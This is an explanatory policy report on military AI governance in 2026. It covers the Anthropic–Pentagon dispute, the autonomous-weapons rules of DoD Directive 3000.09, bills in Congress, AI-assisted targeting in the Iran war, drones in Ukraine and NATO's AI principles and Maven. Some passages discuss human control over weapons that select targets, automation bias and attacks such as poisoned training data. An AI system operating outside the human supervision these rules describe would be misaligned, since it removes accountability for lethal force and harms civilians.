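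The label matters to other suppliers too, because a company negotiating with the Pentagon now has to consider losing other customers as well as the contract. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk.

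### Who sets the limits

Both courts ruled on the label, not on whether the military may use AI for the two purposes that Anthropic refused. So it is still undecided who sets the limits on the military's use of AI.

Companies can limit how the government uses their AI only through their contracts, and "any lawful use" terms take that power away. In NSPM-11, Trump also barred suppliers from disabling a system and told agencies to drop companies that repeatedly resist. The executive therefore sets most of the limits for now, and it can change them without a vote. Courts can enforce the law, but only if someone brings a case, and people rarely learn that an agency has watched them.

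Congress could write the limits into statute, as Nguyen recommends. A statute would address both the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives and Anthropic's complaint about outdated law. It would also bind every supplier equally, so no company would lose business by being careful. But Congress is slow, models change every few months, and Horowitz warns that parts of the administration may not feel bound by the statute.

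### The White House Accord

The companies' most recent promises to the government concern their own conduct. On 29 September 2026 AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House set deadlines for carrying it out, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

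The companies are thus due to hire auditors a month before the standards are ready, so the auditors may have little to measure the companies against at first. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a date is more likely to be embarrassed than punished. Still, outside auditors could give the Pentagon better evidence about a supplier than the four-page memo it relied on in March. The published commitments do not settle what the military may do with a model it obtains.

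The White House is accepting safety commitments from six companies, including Anthropic, which the Pentagon still excludes as a risk.

### Why several suppliers mean faster adoption

The dispute gave the government a strong reason to buy from several companies. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Freedberg that NSPM-11 was less about Anthropic than about "dependency on single suppliers". An agency with three suppliers can lose one and keep working, which makes it safer to build AI into important work.

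Competition also speeds up deliveries, because the Pentagon favours suppliers that can meet its 30-day target for new models. If three companies each released a model every three months, the Pentagon would have a new one to test and install about once a month, rather than once every three months from a single supplier. No company wants its model to be missing from the Pentagon's networks, so each has a reason to help its product through security approval quickly. However, every model needs its own checks, and the extra testing tends to slow deliveries. Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, favours speed but told Freedberg that without proper testing it is "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

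AI suppliers compete on the uses they permit as well as on quality. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. If one company refuses a use and another accepts it, the military moves the work to the second, so the refusal delays it only until the switch is complete. Holland & Knight expects the Pentagon to consider companies' willingness to support all lawful military uses when it awards contracts. A cautious company would then have to drop its limits to keep the business.

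This pressure weakens when one company has a capability the others lack. The NSA's reported use of Mythos suggests that a supplier with a clear technical lead can keep some government customers even after a public break with the president. Such leads tend to be short, however, and with each new rival the government loses less by turning away a reluctant supplier.

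## Rules for autonomous weapons and the use of AI in war

The courts in the Anthropic dispute did not decide when the armed forces may use autonomous weapons. The main American rule on the subject is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon introduced in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each strike, though many people believe it does. It also bans no type of weapon and does not cover the targeting software that US forces relied on in their 2026 war with Iran.

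### What the directive requires

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets once activated. If operators can monitor it and stop it before it does unacceptable damage, it is "operator-supervised", but it is still autonomous because it does not need their approval. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may use software to find targets, track them or time the shot.

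The operator may select a group of targets instead of a single one, but it must be a particular group, such as a specific formation of enemy tanks, because the definition of a target group excludes general classes and types. A drone sent against that formation is semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any tank of a given model is autonomous.

A weapon's category also depends on how a force intends to use it. Tan cites the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each attack, so in practice the drones were semi-autonomous. A commander who wanted to let them choose their own targets would generally need approval first, even if doing so required only a change of settings.

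Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Tan, US diplomats said at the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. For instance, a ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to respond, while a crew watching a parked rocket launcher may have hours.

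People can therefore exercise their judgement well before the strike. A commander might study an area, find no civilians there and release a drone for 30 minutes to attack any armoured vehicle it detects. The drone would attack without further approval, but a person would have chosen the weapon, the place and the time. The directive could allow this if the drone had passed its reviews. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for new instructions.

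Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 definition refers only to an "operator", but the new glossary defines an operator as a person, which makes the change less significant.

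### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They check that it leaves room for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and limits the harm from failures. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

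In the second review, before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official. The reviewers now want evidence, including results from realistic tests and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. The weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings later change beyond what the reviewers approved.

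The research official in the first review is currently Emil Michael, who also leads much of the push for speed. Under the directive, only the deputy secretary can waive this review, so Michael's Barrier Removal Board cannot.

| System | Does it need the senior review? |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank an operator chose | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| A Patriot battery in automatic mode, shooting down missiles aimed at a base | No, if the crew can step in |
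| A supervised weapon that protects an uncrewed ship from attacking drones | No |
| A device that disables equipment without physical force | No |
| A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them unaided | Yes, at both stages |
| A cyber weapon, or software that recommends targets | The directive does not apply |

The exemptions for defensive weapons cover attacks on objects, not people. They make sense because an incoming missile leaves little time to decide and has nobody on board. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

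The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of such waivers. This partly answers a complaint in Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive can waive or quietly revise a directive without Congress. Lawmakers would know about a waiver, but the notification requirement does not let them veto it.

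The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Tan interprets the directive to mean that the US military doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. That goes further than the directive itself, which sets out how such a weapon could be approved. Tan found no reports that the United States has deployed one, but also no official statement that it hasn't.

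### The overdue update

By early December, the Pentagon had neither published the update that NSPM-11 required by 3 September 2026 nor explained the delay. Officials may have signed the update without releasing it, but the Pentagon published both earlier versions.

The planners of the Autonomous Warfare Command were due to instruct the services on careers in robotics by 4 December, according to the memo Vincent obtained.

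Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June that a hasty revision could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risk if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Testing matters to troops because a weapon that confuses one armoured vehicle with another may attack its own side.

Outside experts have proposed different changes to the definitions. CSIS would extend the term "autonomous weapon system" to software that commands weapons. For example, a program might watch camera feeds, pick out a truck and order the nearest drone to destroy it. No person chose the truck, but the drone might not count as autonomous because it followed an order. A lawyer could argue that the program and the drone already form one weapon system, but an explicit rule would remove the doubt.

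Under the definition CSIS proposes, software would still have to select and engage targets without further human intervention to be covered. This is narrower than CSIS's own description of the proposal, which says it would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. A program that recommends 500 targets and waits for an officer to approve each one would not be covered. The proposal therefore applies more to software that armed forces may soon have than to most of what they use today.

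Tan, writing for the legal website Just Security, would keep the current categories and clarify their limits. In Tan's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to hide by the time the drones arrive. An operator selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for its tanks one by one, or who would be responsible if it hit something else. Tan also worries that "any armored vehicle" might pass as a target group, but the glossary already excludes such general classes, so the scattered formation is the better reason for a revision.

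### What Congress may put into law

Senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and the Senate committee included many of their ideas in its draft of the 2027 defence act. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares that draft with the House version. Only the House version had passed its chamber by mid-October. The two chambers usually agree on a joint text in December or January, and the provisions could change or be dropped before then.

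Section 1647 of the Senate draft would require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" for autonomous weapons and for AI used in targeting. A commander or operator would have to understand the situation, ensure the attack was legal and be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" it. Like the directive, the section would not require a person to approve every strike. The Pentagon would also have to sort systems into two tiers by the danger they pose to its personnel and to civilians, and keep a record of failures.

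The draft would ban three uses of AI outright:

- launching or detonating nuclear weapons
- certain kinds of surveillance inside the United States
- lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement.

The nuclear ban would write into law a rule close to one in President Biden's rescinded framework. It is less clear how far the ban would apply to the warning systems that inform a president's decision. The ban on lethal force is weaker than it looks because it relies on the same vague word, "appropriate", as the directive.

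The ban on lethal force comes from a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin. Her version let the defense secretary waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances, provided that the weapon made no more errors than a trained person doing the same job. The committee left out the waiver, so a secretary could not get around the ban by declaring an emergency. But Slotkin's condition had a practical advantage, because the Pentagon would have had to measure the error rates of people as well as weapons.

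The House version has fewer specific limits but covers more of what the armed forces do now. Its section 1524 would require Directive 3000.09 to be updated to also cover AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. When the House committee first proposed extending the directive to mission planning, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the extension a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

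Requiring three senior officials to approve every substantial change to targeting software could also conflict with Hegseth's 30-day target for new models. The officials would have to repeat the review almost constantly or define "substantial" very narrowly. Both versions of the act call for sorting AI systems into categories, which might let the Pentagon reserve the slowest checks for the riskiest uses.

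### How software can narrow a human decision

Maven falls outside the current directive because it recommends targets and people approve them. But much of the choice may be made before the approving officer sees anything, because the software selects, labels and orders the objects shown. An officer with two minutes per target can check that the coordinates match the building on the screen, but probably cannot check that the building is labeled correctly.

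People also tend to accept a computer's suggestions too readily, a habit called automation bias. Just Security cites reports that Israeli officers often treated the output of Lavender, a targeting system, as though it were a human decision. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

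Even careful officers need to know when the software is likely to be wrong. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Those figures are a poor guide to today's models, but they show how much weather can affect a vision model's accuracy.

Decision-support software can also improve decisions. It might show a commander that people have moved back into a district, or cut a search from hours to seconds, which leaves more time to check the result. But commanders can use that time to attack more targets instead, and none of the proposals before Congress limits the pace of strikes.

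### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US forces, confirmed in March that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data and make decisions faster. The US military had already used Maven in 2019, in the operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, but it used AI on a far larger scale in Iran.

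In a sworn statement in June, the Pentagon's AI chief said that the government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. "Contributed" could mean anything from summarising reports to proposing targets. He made the statement as part of a lawsuit against xAI, a Pentagon supplier, so he had some reason to stress how useful Grok was.

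In a video statement quoted by Newswav, Cooper said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Outsiders have had little chance to check this. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said he didn't have enough detail to know whether a person always approved the strikes, and that he was not looking for that much detail, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

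Speed is the advantage for which there are public numbers. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 US and Israeli targets over 40 days, a pace it called "near unprecedented in modern conflict".

At a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, the time available to decide on each target depended on how many teams shared the work. If 50 teams had shared it equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target, while five teams would have had about seven minutes. The speed of the campaign also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. Just Security concludes that nobody can say definitively that AI made the pace possible.

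Investigators would need to record what was hit in a sample of strikes with and without AI to judge accuracy as well as speed. *Report on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conduct of Military Strikes* (Ansari, 2026), an amendment proposed for the House bill, would have required the Pentagon to report on AI's role in the strikes from 28 February to 10 June. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still urging lawmakers to ask how the Pentagon used AI for targeting and how it protected civilians.

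### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 175 people, most of them children, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site. In March, Pentagon investigators preliminarily found that US forces had hit the school by mistake. Later reports indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. In July the Pentagon had still not publicly completed its investigation.

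Public evidence neither shows nor rules out that AI chose the school or that an AI error caused the strike. In March, Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in Minab. This informed opinion about the risk doesn't establish what happened.

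Maven might have proposed the building, displayed an outdated record that people had entered, or played no part. If it displayed an outdated record, the software would have worked as intended while helping people act faster on bad information.

The reported warnings matter whichever of these is true. If commanders went ahead despite them, a rule requiring human approval of every strike would not have saved the school, because humans approved this one. A rule that blocks a strike until someone resolves a warning about old intelligence might have saved it.

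### Drone autonomy in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI has mostly helped people operate drones that they still direct. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, but a small attack drone can need three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides on the attack. Most drones also depend on a radio link, and they usually crash or drift away if an enemy jams the link or a hill blocks it.

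Both problems give armies a reason to want more autonomy. Software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine. If the pilot chooses a vehicle and the drone follows it through the last seconds after jamming cuts the signal, the drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition, because the pilot still selected the target.

Ukraine used a similar division of work in Operation Spiderweb, its attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Tan writes that operators selected the final targets on their screens. The drones' software could identify and rank targets, and adjust the flight path even after losing the radio signal.

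AI also helps at headquarters. Ukraine's Delta system, which grew from a digital map that volunteers made in 2016, puts information from drones, satellites, sound sensors and civilian reports on a shared map and uses AI to analyse live video. It now helps Ukraine coordinate around 400 types of drone. Russian military writers have called it a Ukrainian advantage. US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta links every drone, sensor and weapon in one network, while American systems remain fragmented.

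These are expert judgements, and CSIS gives no figure for what autonomy itself adds. The 80% share measures how much both armies use drones, most of which people fly by remote control. A fair test would compare the hit rates of similar drones under the same jamming, with and without the autonomy software.

The main dispute is whether anyone has yet used a fully autonomous drone in the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. CSIS contradicts itself, writing first that no one has fielded a fully autonomous drone and that Russia has come closest, but later that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems".

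A drone's abilities don't reveal how its operators used it. Engineers who examine a wreck can find a camera and a powerful processor, but they may not be able to tell whether someone picked the target before launch. A similar argument followed a 2021 UN report on Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drones had attacked retreating forces autonomously, while the manufacturer said that an operator was meant to carry out every strike.

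## How NATO has approached AI

American rules on military AI bind only American forces, which would probably fight a major war alongside allies. NATO's 32 members each decide which AI their armed forces may use. The alliance can agree on common principles and buy software for its own headquarters, but it can't order a national army to adopt or abandon a system.

### How 32 governments agree on a policy

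NATO's main political body, the North Atlantic Council, has one seat for each member and adopts a text without a vote if no government objects. The Digital Policy Committee leads the work on AI, and defence ministers or heads of government then endorse the main documents.

This procedure makes the documents cautious. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*. Allies also tend to agree on wording that each government can interpret in its own way.

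Most of the forces NATO would use in a war belong to its members. A Dutch frigate follows Dutch law even when a NATO commander directs it. NATO itself owns little more than its headquarters, some surveillance aircraft and the networks that connect them. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys and runs those networks. It is merging several Secret-level networks into one that will serve 32 NATO locations and expects to finish at the end of 2027, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

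NATO can therefore require its own staff to follow a rule on AI, but it can only ask national forces to do so. It has a regular way of asking, the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which members agree on the forces and equipment each should provide.

### The six principles of 2021

NATO defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. They wanted the alliance to set an example of responsible use, adopt AI faster, protect its own technology and guard against hostile uses. Most of the detail concerned responsible use, and the ministers agreed on six Principles of Responsible Use.

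| Principle | What it demands in practice |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Lawyers check that a force can use the system within national and international law, including the law of armed conflict. |
| Responsibility and accountability | A headquarters can name the person who answers for a decision, even if software proposed it. |
| Explainability and traceability | Staff understand roughly how a system reaches its results, and reviewers can reconstruct what it did. |
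| Reliability | Developers define what the system is for and test it for that use throughout its life. A model tested on ships needs new tests before it looks for trucks. |
| Governability | Operators can notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off. |
| Bias mitigation | Developers look for unintended bias in the software and its data, such as a model that recognises civilians less well in one region than in another. |

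None of NATO's six principles requires a person to approve each strike. The second calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is as loose as the wording of the American directive on autonomous weapons. A weapon that selects its own targets could meet all six if its makers had tested it, its crew could stop it and a commander was accountable for its use.

The ministers described the principles as a "baseline" and noted that some members already had their own. The Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles in 2020, and all of them have close counterparts on NATO's list. The main addition is lawfulness, so the United States, the largest member, had to change very little in 2021.

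### What the allies added in 2024

ChatGPT appeared a year after the first strategy, and by 2024 the strategy looked dated. At their Washington summit in July 2024, the allies endorsed a revised version that kept the six principles unchanged. The new version describes generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and sound, and calls it "vital for NATO to use these technologies, where applicable, as soon as possible".

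The revised strategy also aims for "growing interoperability between all AI systems throughout the Alliance", meaning that one country's equipment can use data from another's. *NATO's digital arsenal*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations, explains why this is difficult. NATO's standard data link, Link 16, dates from a time when computers could not handle raw sensor data from many sources. A radar therefore shares only confirmed targets. It discards faint echoes as clutter, although combining them with another country's data might reveal an aircraft that neither radar could identify alone. AI systems could use the discarded data, but only if armies first agree on how to store, label and send it.

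For testing, the allies planned to use a network of centres linked to the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), a NATO agency that supports start-ups. By March 2024 the network had 182 test centres in 28 countries, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026). Shared test methods would help small members most, since Estonia, for example, could rely on an Italian laboratory's results instead of building its own laboratory.

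The section on hostile uses mainly covers the risk that opponents will use AI-driven disinformation to sway elections, divide the allies and demoralise troops in a conflict. An enemy could also attack the alliance's own AI. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, lists theft of a model's files, false training data, blinded sensors and damage to data centres. She argues that these types of attack are not new but will do more harm once commanders depend on AI to see and decide. She also finds that people are still the weakest point, because they fall for phishing and lose skills that they hand over to machines. Her study drew on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, so it is an informed forecast rather than a record of actual attacks.

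NATO called for "measurable steps" to integrate AI into national forces but published no figures or dates by which to measure them. It also called on the alliance to speed up "the responsible adoption of AI capabilities in a responsible manner".

### The review board and the limits of its power

Defence ministers set up the Data and AI Review Board in October 2022 to turn the principles into working procedures. Each member nominates one expert, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board writes guidance, collects good practice and gives members a place to compare their methods.

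Its most important task is to write a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO intends this to be a process standard, so it would cover how a team builds and tests a system rather than set a minimum accuracy for tasks such as identifying tanks. In the meantime, people who run AI projects in NATO's own bodies periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. Although they know their projects best, they also have the most to lose from a bad result.

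National governments may choose whether to use the board's tools. Its published functions do not include the power to inspect a member's weapon, demand the records of a strike or suspend a system. The allies also instructed it not to "raise unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance", so a member that finds a proposed check too slow can cite the board's founding document to oppose the check.

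The board began work on the standard when it first met, in February 2023. NATO's timeline of its technology policy, updated on 30 November 2026, records that start but no finished standard. The board may have issued one that the timeline omits. If it has not, the work has been under way for more than three and a half years.

### The turn to faster adoption

At the 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which armed forces should take no more than 24 months to adopt and integrate a new product. Governments should speed up their buying procedures, commit money and "accept risk". The plan also provides for NATO standards of approval, so that a government can trust a product that others have already tested.

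Twenty-four months is quick for a radar or a vehicle but very slow for a frontier model, which the Pentagon now wants within 30 days of release. An army that used the whole period would receive a model several generations old. The limit makes more sense for the platform a model runs on, if the army can replace the model separately.

In July 2026 NATO's leaders met in Ankara and endorsed the Innovation Scale-Up Package, which addresses a problem for small suppliers. A start-up with a good prototype often can't borrow money for production until it has orders, and an army may not place orders until the firm can produce. NATO now publishes a combined list of its members' needs so that lenders can see the likely demand. It has also appealed to private investors and created the NATO Engine, a body to help firms find production capacity, particularly in civilian factories. These measures will help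 drone makers more than software companies, which don't need factories.

The summit declaration devotes one sentence to AI: "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." A cloud is a set of data centres that many users share over a network. A warfighting cloud would presumably let a Polish air-defence battery use data from a French aircraft and an American satellite. NATO's leaders gave no date, budget or design for the cloud, and they did not specify whose models they were adopting.

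The declaration doesn't mention the six principles. In their 2022 Strategic Concept, the allies had promised both to adopt new technology and to use it responsibly. The omission may mean little because the text has only six paragraphs, but it matches the order of priorities in everything the leaders agreed in 2025 and 2026.

### NATO's own Maven

NATO's largest practical step was to buy the Maven Smart System from Palantir for Allied Command Operations, the command that runs its military operations. It completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after outlining its requirements. A researcher at RUSI, a London defence institute, called that speed "insane by defence standards" in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025). He added that such software usually takes years to buy and certify.

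NATO's members agreed to buy Maven from Palantir without inviting other bids, which saved time. A spokesperson said nine NATO countries were already using Maven, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*. Pierre Vandier, the French admiral who heads NATO's transformation command, said the alliance chose an "off-the-shelf" product that the United States already used because this was the fastest way to meet an urgent need. He saw "no real competitor", according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*.

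A team of eight at the military headquarters in Mons, Belgium, then connected Maven to the programs that NATO staff already used. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who leads the team, said in June 2026 that it had linked 15 systems in under a year, according to *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA. The linked systems include NATO's systems for targeting, intelligence and following current operations. An officer can see all three kinds of information together and build small applications that use it.

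NATO's Maven can run models from several companies. The headquarters names France's Mistral and America's Meta, and plans to add more. Both companies have released models that customers can download and run on their own machines, which suits a closed military network.

On 22 June 2026 Maven reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability, meaning the software met all the command's requirements. NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately cleared it for the classified network. David said this allowed its use for "everything, including exercises, missions, and activities", according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The project took about 21 months from the first outline of the requirement, which would have met the 24-month limit.

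The milestone shows that Maven works as ordered, but it does not show that Maven improves decisions, and NATO has published little evidence on whether it does. Maven had more than 10,000 users by the second half of 2026. In a large exercise that spring, it automated scenario writing and the imaginary enemy's moves, which helps the people who run exercises but does not test targeting. When Maven was in use at two headquarters, Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

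By 30 November everyone in Allied Command Operations had access to Maven, and NATO planned to extend it to the rest of its organisation, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. David said that senior commanders supported it but that many officers of his own rank preferred to "stick with the PowerPoint".

Maven gives countries a better way to enforce the limits they place on their data. Members often share intelligence with conditions attached, which staff have had to remember and respect. Now a country can label an image "not for targeting", and Maven will keep it off the screens where staff choose targets. "You can't even make the mistake anymore," the team's head of AI, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, says in AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. He is promoting his own project, and the label works only if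 someone attaches it correctly, but it clearly makes a promise about responsible use easier to keep.

### When Washington closed access to Mythos and Fable

For 18 days in June 2026, American export controls barred foreigners from using Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable models for cyber operations. The ban forced the company to shut the models down worldwide. The government lifted it on 30 June, a week before the Ankara summit.

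The allies wanted Mythos mainly for defence. In a US government test, it found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. A country without access could not use it to check its own military networks for similar weaknesses, but an attacker with a comparable model could search those networks for them. At first only a few countries, including Britain, were allowed to evaluate it.

Washington had reason to be cautious, because each new user of such a tool is another possible source of leaks, but a ban on all foreigners treated a NATO ally no better than a rival. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend the summit partly to assure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to AI.

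Access to Mythos later widened. Anthropic had announced in June that it would extend Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model, to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The European Commission was still seeking access on 1 July and was using an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, while it waited. According to Axios, the US Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it chooses. An ally that built Mythos into its cyber defences would have to plan for losing it at short notice.

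The summit declaration commits the allies to "powerful AI models" but does not mention that one member can decide whether the others may use the most powerful ones.

### The case for common American software

The strongest argument for Maven is that it already works at scale. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, said he had "yet to find anything" that combined such diverse data so flexibly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. Grynkewich is American, but Vandier, who is French, reached a similar view. A better European system due in 2029 would not help if Russia attacked next year.

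A common system also spares 32 countries from building links between dozens of national ones. Ten countries with different command systems would need 45 links to connect every pair directly, but only 10 to connect through one shared platform. A shared open standard would reduce the number of links just as much, but governments would first have to agree on it.

NATO denies that buying from Palantir means losing control. David told AFCEA that the alliance owns its data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update. In October 2026 Palantir said that neither it nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven (Seyfferth, 2026, *Palantir versichert Europa*). Palantir is the seller, but its claim is plausible for software that runs in NATO's own data centres. The Mythos shutdown, by contrast, affected a model that users reached through Anthropic.

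### The case against it

A supplier or its government can exert influence without switching anything off. ECFR's best example is the Storm Shadow, a European cruise missile that Britain and France gave to Ukraine. Its mission-planning software and data fell under American arms-export rules, so at first Ukraine could not fire the missiles at targets inside Russia without Washington's approval.

Control over future versions also matters. NATO may decide when to install an update to Maven, but Palantir's engineers write it. ECFR describes a similar problem with an American software standard for drones. The standard is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages it, and developers at two European drone makers said they could not see large parts of the code. Without being able to read the code, a government can't be sure what the software allows or adapt it freely.

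ECFR therefore proposes that every member be able to inspect the code and that a multinational authority certify and distribute it. It compares this to Linux, an operating system that many companies adapt and none controls. Under the proposal, Europe, Canada and Ukraine would build their own if the United States refused.

European governments have already begun to look for alternatives, mostly one by one:

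- France tested its own system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise in June 2026 and wants a version ready for the field by mid-2027.
- Germany has left Palantir off its shortlist for a system it hopes to deploy in 2027. A person familiar with the choice told Reuters that the candidates should cover about 80% of the need within a year.
- The Netherlands uses some Palantir software but wants a European replacement within two years.
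- Denmark signed a seven-year deal that includes Maven, and now wants local software instead, according to Euronews (2026).

The Dutch arms procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, said Europe has plenty of knowledge about AI but that it is "very fragmented, and that is the problem". France and Germany illustrate his point. On 17 July, their leaders promised to develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" with Arcadia as the starting point (Stanciuc, 2026, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). By September, internal German notes warned that work with Arcadia "must not undermine national efforts" to build a German platform. Officials feared replacing an American dependency with a French one, according to *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026).

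If each large country builds its own system, Europe could become less dependent on Washington but also less able to fight together. According to the German notes, Berlin's platform will have to exchange information with France's, which suggests a more practical solution. NATO could keep Maven for now and insist on published data formats and interfaces, so that members can join with different software and the alliance can later replace Palantir.

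NATO's current efforts to involve European companies achieve only part of this. DIANA chose 10 start-ups from 425 applicants to add AI tools to Maven. Their work gives NATO more tools to choose from, but each tool that works only on Maven makes it harder for NATO to leave the platform.

NATO's announcement of the system's 22 June milestone names Mistral and Meta but not Palantir. Startmag's *NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia* attributes the omission to members' differing opinions of the company.

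### Can the principles hold?

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 leaves out ethics and promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" instead. But Washington cannot repeal NATO's six principles alone, because the allies adopted them by consensus and would need consensus to drop them. NATO still listed all six on its website at the end of November.

American policy still contains the substance of four of NATO's AI principles: lawfulness, accountability, reliability and governability. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 requires AI to be reliable and controllable, holds commanders responsible and requires officials to obey the law.

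The other two are more open to challenge. The memorandum requires people to be able to monitor a system but not to explain how it reached a result. NATO and the Trump administration also mean different things by bias. NATO wants to reduce unintended bias against people based on traits such as gender or ethnicity, while the administration objects to models that their makers have tuned ideologically. If the allies rewrote the strategy now, American officials would probably challenge the passage on bias and the 2024 warning about "gendered narratives". Governments that want to keep this language therefore have good reason not to reopen the text.

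The principles are most likely to affect practice in NATO's own systems, especially Maven, because the alliance can decide how its staff use those systems. Even there, NATO has to weigh the principles against the demand for speed. Lubecke told AFCEA that machines must communicate directly with each other and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough control to change the outcome of a fight that is going badly. An officer who steps in only when things go wrong could still satisfy the governability principle, but it is harder to see how that officer could be accountable for each decision.

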